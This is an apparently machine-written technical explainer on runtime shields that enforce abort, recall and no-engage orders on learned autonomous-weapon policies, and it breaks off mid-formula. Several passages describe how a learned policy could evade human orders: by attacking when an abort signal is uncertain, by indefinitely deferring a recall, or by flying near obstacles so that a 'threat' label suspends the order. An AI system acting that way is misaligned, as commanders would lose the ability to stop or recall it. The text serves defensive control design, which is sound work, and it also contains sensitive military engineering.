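# Shielded reinforcement learning for enforcing abort orders in autonomous weapons

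## Abort orders, learned policies and runtime shields

Shielded reinforcement learning is a way of building controllers in which a small program, called a shield, stands between a learned policy and the machine that the policy steers. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that picks the machine's next action from its sensor readings. The shield is derived from a formal rule and allows an action only if the machine can still keep the rule afterwards, whatever its surroundings do. Researchers developed the technique on small simulated grids and computer games, and later on robots, cars and aircraft. In an autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets without a further human decision, the relevant rule would be an order to stop.

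### Orders to stop

An abort order is any order that stops an attack. A recall order requires the weapon to break off and return to a stated place or state, such as its launch point. A no-engage order forbids force, either altogether or against a named place or class of object, such as a hospital compound, but the weapon may keep flying and watching. It is much harder to guarantee that a weapon will return than that it will hold fire.

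Either order is useful only while the weapon can still break off. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a weapon whose operator takes part in the initial selection of targets and can override the machine afterwards, but has very little time to do so. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an older list of switching rules for lethal autonomy, includes an override rule that switches off an action only if the weapon has not yet initiated or finalised it. The last step at which the weapon can still break off is the commit point. No controller, learned or hand-written, can carry out an abort order that arrives after this point.

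### Why a penalty in training does not bind a policy

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, acts in an environment, and the usual mathematical picture of that environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it as a tuple $(S, s_I, A, P, R)$:

- $S$ is a finite set of states, and $s_I$ is the one in which every run starts. For a drone, a state might record its position, its remaining fuel and whether an order has arrived.
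- $A$ is the set of actions, such as turning, climbing or releasing a weapon.
- $P$ gives the transition probabilities: for each state and action, how likely each next state is. Only the current state and action count, which is what "Markov" means.
- $R$ is the reward, a number attached to each transition.

A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

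Policies of this sort already exist for simulated combat aircraft. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) trains one for dogfights between two uncrewed aircraft.

A learned policy that is penalized for ignoring abort orders may still attack when it is unsure whether an order is genuine. Suppose a completed attack scores 10 points, breaking off scores 0, and completing an attack after a genuine abort order subtracts 100. If the order is unmistakable, attacking scores −90, so the best policy breaks off. But if the signal is garbled and has only probability $q$ of being a genuine order, attacking has an expected score of $10 - 100q$, which is positive whenever $q$ is below 0.1. The best policy under this reward therefore attacks whenever the signal is less than 10% likely to be a genuine order. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers this threshold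 to 1% but does not remove it.

That describes the best policy, which training only approximates. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey in Communications of the ACM, that penalties give no guarantee even once the agent has stopped exploring and uses what it has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield has to stay on after training. Abort orders make the problem worse, because a policy that encountered few of them in training had little chance to learn from them.

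According to the dogfight paper, direct training in real combat is impossible, so any fielded policy of that kind will meet situations that its simulated training did not contain. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that the performance of such models degrades unpredictably and without warning outside the training distribution. It adds that autonomy is most useful to a military in places without communications, where no human is available as a fail-safe.

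### Three families of remedy

Könighofer and colleagues sort the research on safe reinforcement learning into three families. *Reward shaping* is the penalty method just described. *Constrained* learning adds a second tally, a cost, and keeps it apart from the reward. In its common form the learner solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

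where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is a budget. This stops the policy from buying its way out with a large enough reward. But the limit applies to an average over many runs, and a policy that ignores one abort order in a thousand can sit comfortably inside a small budget. Setting $d$ to zero closes the gap on paper; in practice the learner meets the constraint only approximately, because it estimates the cost from samples.

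*Shielding* blocks unsafe actions at the moment of execution, without changing the reward. Its guarantee covers every run the environment model allows, which is the main reason to consider it for orders that are meant to hold without exception.

*Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis from Graz (Cano Córdoba, 2025), uses a different classification that also includes "restraining bolts", which steer learning by restricting unsafe behaviour, and methods that learn a controller together with a certificate proving it safe.

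### Rules about time

A shield's rule must be in a form that a computer can process, usually linear temporal logic. Each formula in this logic is true or false of a whole sequence of steps. Formulas are built from labels, which are true-or-false facts about the current step, such as "order received" or "inside the permitted zone". They combine these labels using "and", "or", "not" and five operators that express timing.

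| Operator | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{G}\,p$ (always) | $p$ holds now and at every later step | The lift doors are never open between floors |
| $\mathsf{F}\,p$ (eventually) | $p$ holds now or at some later step | The parcel arrives, some day |
| $\mathsf{X}\,p$ (next) | $p$ holds at the next step | The very next train is the express |
| $p\,\mathsf{U}\,q$ (until) | $q$ holds at some step, and $p$ at every step before it | The phone rings until someone answers, and someone does answer |
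| $p\,\mathsf{W}\,q$ (weak until) | As $\mathsf{U}$, except that $q$ may never come, and then $p$ holds for ever | The shop stays shut until the owner unlocks it, even if the owner never comes |

Notation varies, and *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a box for "always" and a circle for "next". The list is also longer than necessary because, as the textbook treatment *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, further operators can be defined from "until" and the ordinary connectives: $\mathsf{F}\,p$ is "true until $p$", and $p\,\mathsf{W}\,q$ is $(p\,\mathsf{U}\,q) \vee \mathsf{G}\,p$. Weak until, $\mathsf{W}$, is useful because military prohibitions often take this form. For example, "no force until headquarters lifts the order" should not count as broken merely because headquarters never lifts it.

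Rules written this way differ in whether a finite record can ever prove a breach. A *safety property* is a rule whose every breach shows at some finite moment. Formally, if $L(\varphi)$ is the set of infinite sequences that rule $\varphi$ allows, then $\varphi$ is a safety property when

$$\sigma \notin L(\varphi) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{0..i}\,\tau \notin L(\varphi).$$

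In words, every forbidden sequence $\sigma$ has a finite beginning $\sigma_{0..i}$ that no continuation $\tau$ can turn into an allowed sequence. "Never release after an abort order" is a safety property because the record up to the moment of release is enough to show a violation. Safety properties can also involve timing, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

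A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happen, so no finite record can show that it has been violated. "Eventually return to base" is a liveness property because a weapon that has loitered for any length of time might still return. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, since a weapon that is not back within the allowed number of steps has violated it. Without a deadline, a shield can give the weaker guarantee that the goal stays reachable. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a shield keeps a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, but whether the drone arrives depends on the policy.

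### The shield in the loop

In the ordinary learning loop, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns a new observation and a reward. Engineers can insert a shield before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the chosen action, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a fallback action, such as turning away.

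Building a shield requires a rule and a model of the environment. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the past events relevant to the rule, such as whether an abort order has arrived. The model is a coarse, finite description of what can follow each action. Alshiekh and colleagues show why the rule alone is not enough with the example of a car heading for a cliff. A program with only the rule "never cross the edge" would detect the breach after the car had gone over. To brake in time, it also needs a model of how a moving car behaves. Similarly, a weapon's shield needs a model to act before an attack reaches its commit point.

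An algorithm then combines the automaton and the model into a game. The controller picks actions, the environment responds with any move that the model permits, and the controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. Solving the game yields the winning region, the set of model states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The result is in effect a lookup table that lists, for each state in the winning region, the actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. At runtime the shield reads the labels, finds the matching row and uses it to filter the policy's actions.

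Current tools automate most of this. The grid-world toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from the environment, so the user does not have to write or even inspect it. The user supplies a property, such as one about the probability that the agent eventually ends up in lava. The toolkit computes the risk of every state-action pair and, at each step of training, gives the learner a mask that marks each available action as allowed or blocked.

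*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the neural network policy as a black box and intervening only where a breach would otherwise follow. A developer can therefore retrain the policy and keep the shield, so long as the rule, the model and the meaning of the labels stay the same. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for a model as the main downside of their method. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. This is a large limitation for an order not to attack a class of object, because obeying the order depends on correct classification.

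### From halting programs to correcting actions

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider concluded that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program step by step and terminate it just before a breach. He described such monitors as "security automata", and his first example has two states. The automaton starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From that second state, it has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor terminates the program if it tries to send one. If "abort order received" replaces the file read and "release" replaces the message, the same automaton expresses the simplest no-engage order.

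Schneider's warning about the example also applies here. A program may have many ways of sending a message, some buried deep in the system, and the rule holds only if the definition of "send" includes them all.

He also found that a monitor of this kind cannot enforce some safety properties. A rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but terminating the program does not stop time from passing. Recall orders with a deadline have the same problem, because shutting down an aircraft's software in flight does not bring the aircraft home.

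Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, dropped the assumption that halting is possible. They worked on reactive hardware, circuits that must produce an output at every tick, so their shield corrects a wrong output immediately, without knowing what comes next. Their running example is a traffic light at a crossing, with three rules: the two roads never both have green, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. The emergency signal resembles an abort order because it is an outside input that overrides whatever the controller was doing. A shield could satisfy all three rules by always showing red on both roads, so Bloem and colleagues required minimum interference as well as correctness. The shield may change the output only when it must, and as little as possible.

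Alshiekh and colleagues then applied the method to learning agents, in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at the AAAI conference in 2018. Their shield works during and after training, and they introduced the pre-shield and post-shield arrangements described above. Könighofer and colleagues point to two related approaches. One is supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables certain actions of lower-level ones. The other is a scheme that Fulton and Platzer developed independently with a theorem prover.

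### How much of this concerns weapons

A limited search of arXiv and the web found no study that attaches a shield to a learned weapon policy and tests it against abort orders. The closest proposal is *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), in which military systems would execute rules of engagement and the commander's intent as machine-enforced clauses. For designated classes of engagement, force would require a separate "allow" verdict from each designated officer's legal interlock. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a sequel. Older designs, such as Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", also check rules before lethal action.

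The closest experimental work is on controlling vehicles safely. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, flew a real drone through a canyon under a formal safety layer that refined its estimate of outside disturbances during the flight. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) applies action shielding to much faster aircraft. Cano Córdoba tested shields in a driving simulator, including some that account for delayed observations. None of this work deals with carrying out a commander's order.

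The application to weapon aborts is therefore largely an inference. The mathematics carries over, because the game treats "release" as another action and "order received" as another label, so a proof about valves or traffic lights still holds when the names change. The empirical support is much weaker. The drone in the canyon faces no adversary. The grid-world toolkit does include one that hunts the agent, but only on a small board whose rules are fully specified in the software. Nobody has published a comparable model of a battlefield, with an opponent and a radio link, and shown that it is accurate.

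## Writing recall and no-engage orders as temporal-logic rules

The simplest no-engage order is

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{noengage} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{release}).$$

The weapon must not release at any step where the label *noengage* is true, but it may release at any other step. Alshiekh and colleagues call this kind of rule an invariance property, and give the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre. An invariance property applies to each step without regard to earlier ones. If the software sets *noengage* only at the step when the message arrives, the rule permits release at the next step, which is surely not what the sender meant.

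The formula also sets how fast the weapon must react. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the environment moves first in each step and the controller responds, so a shield can obey an order in the same step it arrives. Writing $\mathsf{X}\,\neg\mathit{release}$ on the right-hand side would delay the ban on release by one step, and the weapon could then release in the same step as the order.

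### An order that stays in force

A commander who calls off an attack expects it to stay off until someone with authority says otherwise. The rule for this is a latch, which one event switches on and only a different event switches off:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{abort} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{release}\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{rearm})).$$

After an abort order the weapon does not release until a valid rearm order arrives. If none ever arrives, it never releases again.

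The rule needs the weak until. With $\mathsf{U}$ in place of $\mathsf{W}$, it would also require that a rearm order eventually come. No finite record can show that one never will, so the rule would no longer be a safety property. Alshiekh and colleagues call a rule realizable if some controller satisfies it on every run. The version with $\mathsf{U}$ is not realizable, because rearm orders come from headquarters and the weapon cannot produce one. With $\mathsf{W}$, every breach consists of an abort order, a release in the same step or later, and no rearm order from the abort through the release, so the record up to the release is enough to prove the breach.

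The formula has a flaw when both orders arrive in the same step. Weak until is satisfied as soon as its right-hand side holds, so a simultaneous rearm order cancels the abort order at once and the weapon may release in that step. A more cautious version lets the abort order win:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{abort} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{release}\;\mathsf{W}\;(\mathit{rearm} \wedge \neg\mathit{abort}))).$$

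Now only a rearm order that arrives in a step without an abort order lifts the ban.

Both versions let a single rearm order cancel every earlier abort order. That may be wrong if two headquarters have called off the attack for different reasons and only one has reversed its decision. To fix this, each authority $j$ gets its own abort and rearm labels and its own rule, $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{abort}_j \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{release}\;\mathsf{W}\;(\mathit{rearm}_j \wedge \neg\mathit{abort}_j)))$. The weapon may then release only when every authority that stopped it has rearmed it.

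### The latch as an automaton

A shield needs the cautious rule in the form of a state machine. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety automaton as a tuple $(Q, q_0, \Sigma, \delta, F)$, where $Q$ is a set of states, $q_0$ is the starting state, $\Sigma$ is an alphabet of possible label combinations, $\delta$ is a transition function, and $F$ is a set of safe states. A run obeys the rule if the automaton never leaves $F$. The latch needs three states. It starts in Free, and its safe states are Free and Held.

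| State | What happens in the step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No abort order, with or without a release | Free |
| Free | Abort order, no release | Held |
| Free | Abort order and release | Breach |
| Held | Rearm order and no abort order, with or without a release | Free |
| Held | Any other combination of orders, no release | Held |
| Held | Any other combination of orders, and a release | Breach |
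| Breach | Anything | Breach |

Suppose an abort order arrives at step 4. The automaton moves to Held, and if the policy tries to release at step 5, the shield blocks it because a release from Held leads to Breach. At step 9 a rearm order arrives together with a repeated abort order, and the automaton stays in Held. When a rearm order arrives alone at step 12, the automaton returns to Free, and the policy may release from that step on.

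Schneider's monitor permanently bars a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The latch adds one transition, which leads back to the unrestricted state.

Software can generate such tables. Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, use a logic that can count steps and measure intervals, and rely on a theorem that every formula in it has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton. Their software computes the smallest such automaton. Drawing a small automaton by hand is still worthwhile, because the table makes it easier to notice the question about simultaneous orders, which is easy to miss in the formula.

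### Coming home

A recall order in its plainest form is $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{recall} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{home})$: every recall is followed, sooner or later, by the weapon's being home. This is a liveness property. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave the usual formal definition: $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \sigma \in A^* \;\; \exists \tau \succeq \sigma : \; P(\tau),$$

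so that every finite record $\sigma$ has some continuation $\tau$ that satisfies $P$. The recall rule passes this test, because one can take any record and add a step in which the weapon is home and no further recall follows. A safety shield therefore cannot enforce it.

Schneider's automaton for a fair sale has the same difficulty. After a seller takes a customer's money, the automaton blocks every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver, so a seller who then does nothing still complies with the rule.

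A deadline removes the difficulty. Let $\mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\mathit{home}$ stand for $\mathit{home} \vee \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{home} \vee \dots \vee \mathsf{X}^k\mathit{home}$, meaning "home now or within the next $k$ steps". Then

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{recall} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\mathit{home})$$

is a safety property. Its automaton is a countdown with $k+2$ states: one for no recall outstanding, $k$ for the steps that remain, and one for a breach. The deadline also restricts where the weapon may fly before anyone has recalled it, a cost that depends on the environment model.

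Operators who are unsure whether a recall got through will send it again. Under the formula above, the countdown runs from the earliest recall that the weapon has not yet answered, so repeats make no difference. In an example by Pandya and Wakankar, an uncrewed aircraft that enters enemy airspace ($r$) must stay invisible ($p$) until it reaches its target ($q$), within $n$ steps of the most recent $r$. In their sample run, $r$ is true at steps 11, 12 and 13, $q$ never follows, and $n$ is 3. Their formula first fails at step 16, whereas $\mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{\le 3}\,q)$ would fail at step 14. If $r$ were a recall order, each repeat would restart the countdown, and the deadline would never arrive while the operator kept sending the order.

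A weapon that passes over its base and flies on also satisfies the deadline rule. Replacing *home* with $(\mathit{home}\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{rearm})$ requires the weapon to stay at its base until rearmed, and the rule remains a safety property.

A drafter who does not want to fix a deadline can ask for progress instead:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{recall} \rightarrow (\mathit{closer}\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{home})),$$

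where *closer* is true at a step if the weapon's distance from home, as the model measures it, has just fallen. In a finite model the distance cannot keep falling for ever, so the weapon must get home. This is a safety rule that implies the liveness rule. Schneider notes that enforcing a stronger rule always enforces the weaker one too, at the risk of forbidding harmless behaviour. Here the harmless behaviour includes any detour round a storm that takes the aircraft further away for a while.

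### Halting, replacing and delaying

A given monitor may be unable to enforce a rule even if the rule is a safety property. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined Schneider's account by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe a tick of the clock, and a weapon's monitor can likewise only observe the arrival of an order.

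They compare two rules. One forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it, because the breach would be a login and the monitor can stop logins. The other requires a delivery within three time units of a request. It too is a safety property, but the breach happens at a tick, which no monitor can prevent. Their general condition is that for every possible run $\sigma$ outside the rule $P$,

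$$\exists i : \;\; \sigma_{<i} \notin \Sigma^* O \;\;\wedge\;\; \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{<i}\,\tau \notin P \cap U,$$

where $O$ is the set of actions that the monitor can only observe and $U$ is the set of runs in which time never stops. In words, some finite beginning of the run already makes compliance impossible, and it does not end in an action that the monitor was powerless to stop. The latch meets this condition, because every breach ends in a release. The recall deadline fails it, because its breach is a tick that passes with the weapon still in the air. For rules that a finite automaton can express, which include every rule in this section, Basin and colleagues show that a computer can decide whether a halting monitor is able to enforce them, though the problem is PSPACE-complete and so potentially slow for large rules.

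Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more properties if it can both suppress a program's actions and insert its own, rather than only halt the program. Schneider had thought that replacing a bad step with an acceptable one was not materially different from stopping the program. Ligatti and colleagues call the more capable monitor an edit automaton. It can enforce infinite renewal properties, which are roughly those that a run satisfies by returning again and again to a point where its actions so far are acceptable. These include every safety property and some liveness properties.

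In theory, an edit automaton can enforce "return eventually". It usually does this by withholding the program's actions until the record is acceptable again, then releasing them all. *Enforcement Monitoring wrt. the Safety-Progress Classification of Properties* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2009) builds such monitors from an automaton for the rule and gives them a memory to store the withheld actions. The method covers response properties, which include "every recall is followed by a return".

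This works for a bank's computer, which can delay a message for a second without harm, but an aircraft cannot delay its flight until it has flown home, because it must fly to get there. Delaying weapon releases is also dangerous. A monitor that stored a blocked release and let it through after a rearm order would carry out an attack chosen for circumstances that no longer exist. A weapon's shield should instead discard the blocked release and make the policy select an action again.

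The method in *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* is closer to what is needed to enforce a recall. It uses monitors, a special class of edit automata, for industrial controllers that an intruder may have corrupted. The monitors suppress wrong actions and issue correct ones when the controller fails to. A shield with this ability could command the turn for home without waiting for the policy to choose it. If the shield also had an environment model, it could calculate how late the turn can safely begin.

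| Rule | Monitor that can only halt | Shield that replaces actions and has a model |
|---|---|---|
| No release while the order stands | Can enforce it | Can enforce it |
| Home within $k$ clock ticks | Cannot enforce it | Can enforce it while home remains within reach |
| Home eventually | Cannot enforce it | Can keep a return possible |

A liveness rule is still useful for keeping the operator informed. Under a common definition, a monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated" only when no continuation could change the verdict, so it never reports either for $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{recall} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{home})$. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, argue for finer verdicts such as "currently true" and "currently false". A display using such verdicts could show a recall as outstanding from when the weapon receives it until the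 weapon is home.

### Deadlines in seconds

Linear temporal logic measures time in steps, which have no fixed length. Schneider observes that a halting monitor can enforce a limit on waiting if the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no steps. Such a limit would not ensure a recall, since a deadline of $k$ program steps still holds if the flight computer freezes on the way home. Either every step must correspond to a tick of a real clock, or the rule needs a formalism with time built in.

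*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) writes rules as timed automata, which are state machines whose transitions can test or reset continuously running, real-valued clocks. In its light-switch example, the light must stay on for 1 to 5 time units once on, and must blink at least once every 3 time units while off.

The timed post-shield of Bloem and colleagues copies the system's output as long as nothing is wrong. If the system produces an output from which the shield could no longer guarantee the rule, the shield takes control and substitutes its own. It may also step in before any error, when further delay would leave the winning region, which Bloem and colleagues call a last-chance action. Because the shield cannot detect whether the system was about to act in time, they exempt these actions from the requirement that a shield interfere only when necessary.

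A recall with a deadline calls for a timed shield. After the recall, a policy can keep the aircraft circling without breaking the rule until the last moment at which it can turn for home and still meet the deadline. The shield could leave the policy alone until that moment and then turn the aircraft itself. Bloem and colleagues also build versions that are guaranteed to hand control back, either eventually or within a fixed time. They tested their post-shields on a reinforcement learner that controls a platoon of cars, so extending this result to a recalled weapon is an inference.

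### Keeping a return possible

Some recalls have no sensible deadline, for instance when the weapon has to wait for a safe corridor. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, work with a restricted form of temporal logic that allows goals of this kind. In a GR(1) specification, short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the system:

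$$\Big(\theta^{e} \wedge \mathsf{G}\rho^{e} \wedge \bigwedge_i \mathsf{GF}\,J^{e}_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^{s} \wedge \mathsf{G}\rho^{s} \wedge \bigwedge_j \mathsf{GF}\,J^{s}_j\Big).$$

On each side, $\theta$ describes the start, $\rho$ restricts single steps, and $\mathsf{GF}\,J$ means that $J$ holds infinitely often. When formulas are restricted to this form, the time to build a controller grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas for full linear temporal logic it is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

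The rule "every recall is followed by a return" does not have the form $\mathsf{GF}\,J$, but it can be put in that form with a method that Georgescu and colleagues use. They raise a flag when a triggering event occurs and require the flag to be down infinitely often. For a recall, the flag $\mathit{outstanding}$ would go up when the order is given and come down when the weapon is home, and the guarantee would be $\mathsf{GF}\,\neg\mathit{outstanding}$.

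The shield then blocks any action that would let the environment permanently prevent the goal from being reached. As with the drone battery in the previous section, this keeps the goal within reach without making the policy pursue it. Georgescu and colleagues write that liveness stays achievable from every state the system visits but is "strictly not enforced" by the shield. A policy that earns more reward near the target than at home could therefore put off its return indefinitely without the shield ever blocking an action. *Follow the STARs* partly addresses this with a shield for a broad class of liveness rules. The operator can make its enforcement more aggressive when needed, and a recall would be an obvious time to do so.

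The method forces the drafter to state what a return depends on. In Georgescu and colleagues' main example, a pump must eventually clear water from a mine but may not run while methane is present. Their software found the goal unrealizable at first because methane might never clear, so they had to add an assumption that two consecutive steps without methane keep recurring. For a recalled weapon, the equivalent assumption is that a route home keeps opening for long enough to fly it, which an opponent can prevent.

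### What counts as release

A rule constrains only what its labels describe. Someone has to decide whether the label *release* applies to each command the policy can issue, and the logic doesn't help with that decision.

The label *release* has to describe the command that leads to separation. If it becomes true when a sensor detects that a munition has left the aircraft, the shield can observe the event but not prevent it, and the latch is unenforceable under Basin and colleagues' criterion. If the weapon is itself the munition, nothing separates, and the natural candidate for the label is the command that takes the weapon past its commit point.

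Schneider warns that the list must include every way of performing the forbidden act, which is a reason to list the permitted actions instead. His fair-sale automaton does this by permitting one kind of action after payment and forbidding the rest. A latch on the same pattern would list the commands that are plainly not releases, such as steering and radio, and treat everything else as a release. Forgetting a command would then cause a needless block instead of an attack. The drawback is that a harmless new function will not work under an abort order until someone classifies it.

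Jamming and target designation are harder to classify. A weapon that holds its own fire while marking a target for another aircraft satisfies $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{noengage} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{release})$ but may completely defeat the purpose of the order, which is a strong reason to forbid *designate* as well. The case for forbidding jamming is less clear, because jamming can be part of an attack but can also protect an aircraft on its way home. A ban might lead to the loss of the weapon that the recall was meant to bring back. Lawyers and commanders have to decide whether either act is a use of force. The drafter's job is to give each act its own label, so that one order can forbid release alone and another can forbid all three.

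Many orders are limited to a place or a class of object. For a zone $z$, the latch becomes

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{abort}_z \rightarrow ((\mathit{release} \rightarrow \mathit{clear}_z)\;\mathsf{W}\;(\mathit{rearm}_z \wedge \neg\mathit{abort}_z))),$$

where $\mathit{clear}_z$ is true only if the system has positively established that the effects of the release would fall outside the zone. The obvious alternative, forbidding release when a label $\mathit{inside}_z$ is true, treats doubt the opposite way: if the system does not know where the target is, $\mathit{inside}_z$ stays false and the release goes ahead. The same formula serves for a class of object such as ambulances, but then its value depends on a perception system's ability to recognise one. Each zone or class adds an independent latch, so $n$ of them have $2^n$ combinations of Free and Held.

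A drafter who distrusts a single reading might require $\mathit{clear}_z$ to hold for several steps in a row before a release. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study rules that depend on the last $k+1$ states, mainly limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. They prove that a shield for such a rule needs to remember exactly $k$ past states. Under their definition, the rule does not apply until $k+1$ states exist. This hardly matters for a speed limit, but a weapon could release without the required check in the first few steps after start-up, so the drafter has to forbid release during those steps separately.

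### When rules conflict

Schneider recommends writing a large policy as a collection of small rules joined by "and", so that a run fails if it breaks any one of them. This makes each rule easy to read but gives none of them priority. If recall requires the weapon to go forward, and both collision avoidance and a geofence (a boundary that it must not cross) forbid this, no action satisfies all three rules. A shield must therefore keep the weapon out of such situations. If the environment can force one from the starting state, the combined rule is unrealizable and no shield exists.

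Holding fire seldom causes this trouble, since refraining from release is almost always possible. One exception would be an aircraft that cannot land safely with its munition aboard. Recall then requires it to drop the munition, which the latch forbids. The rules contradict each other unless the drafter has given unarmed jettison its own label.

The usual cure is to make the weaker rule conditional on the stronger. In the mine, one rule turns the pump on after high water and another turns it off after methane. Georgescu and colleagues' original specification assumed that the two never occur together. When they do, the repaired version reads $\mathsf{G}((\mathit{highwater} \wedge \neg\mathit{methane}) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{pump})$, so methane wins. A weapon whose drafters rank collision avoidance above the geofence, and the geofence above recall, might have these rules:

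- $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{collision}$, without exceptions.
- $\mathsf{G}((\mathit{inside} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\neg\mathit{inside}) \rightarrow \mathit{threat})$, so that the weapon may leave the permitted area only while a collision threatens, together with $\mathsf{G}(\neg\mathit{inside} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{\le m}(\mathit{inside} \vee \mathit{threat}))$, which gives it $m$ steps to return once the threat has passed.
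- $\mathsf{G}((\mathit{outstanding} \wedge \mathit{inside} \wedge \neg\mathit{threat}) \rightarrow \mathit{closer})$, with the distance home measured along routes that stay inside the fence.

The recall rule takes this form so that a threat suspends the order without cancelling it. The alternative $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{recall} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{\le k}(\mathit{home} \vee \mathit{threat}))$ would discharge the order as soon as another aircraft came near. Even the better form fails if *threat* stays true forever. A policy that gains from staying out might learn to fly close to obstacles to keep *threat* true, so *threat* should depend as little as possible on the policy's own actions.

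The ranking is open to dispute. Putting collision avoidance first seems natural for an aircraft that carries people or flies near them, but a commander might well rather lose an uncrewed weapon than let it cross a neutral country's border.

Pandya and Wakankar rank rules differently, by dividing them into hard and soft requirements. The controller must meet hard requirements at every step and soft ones on as many inputs as it can. A ban on weapon release would be hard, for example, and a preferred route home would be soft. But their software optimizes soft requirements for the average over all possible inputs, looking a set number of steps ahead. An opponent may act in ways that are far from that average, so a rule that matters against an opponent should be hard.

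Georgescu and colleagues go further and let software resolve conflicts during operation. When the software observes something the specification had ruled out, it weakens the assumptions, and if the rules are then unrealizable, it weakens the guarantees too. In the mine, with methane and high water occurring together, the learner with this adaptive shield satisfied the repaired rules in every evaluation run, while one with a fixed shield for both original rules satisfied the repaired rules in none. The perfect score therefore includes meeting a guarantee that had been weakened.

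In the other test, a submarine game, oxygen ran out faster than the specification assumed. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero and dropped some of the obligations to reach divers at certain depths. That is sensible in the game, but a recall is also an obligation to reach a place, and a shield that repaired itself this way could drop the recall in flight to preserve its other rules. If a recall order may ever be dropped, the people who write the rules should decide before launch when that can happen.

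## Computing the shield and finding the last moment an abort can work

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the winning region by working backwards from the breach. The same calculation locates the commit point of an attack.

### Two automata and a game

The calculation starts from two automata. One is the rule, such as the three-state latch for abort orders. The other is the environment model, which reads the current label and the agent's action at each step and moves to its own error state if the world does something the model rules out. The model must be conservative, which means it may allow events that never happen but must allow everything the real environment can do.

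Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The rule automaton has six safe states, which record the valve's position and how recently it changed. The model has 100 states, one for each litre.

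The software runs the two automata side by side as a game. A state of the game is a pair $(q, q_M)$, with $q$ from the rule and $q_M$ from the model. In each step the environment picks a label $l$, the controller answers with an action $a$, and both automata move:

$$\delta((q,q_M),\,l,\,a) = \big(\delta(q,(l,a)),\; \delta_M(q_M,(l,a))\big).$$

If $F$ and $F_M$ are the safe states of the rule and the model, and $Q$ and $Q_M$ are all their states, then the safe states of the game are

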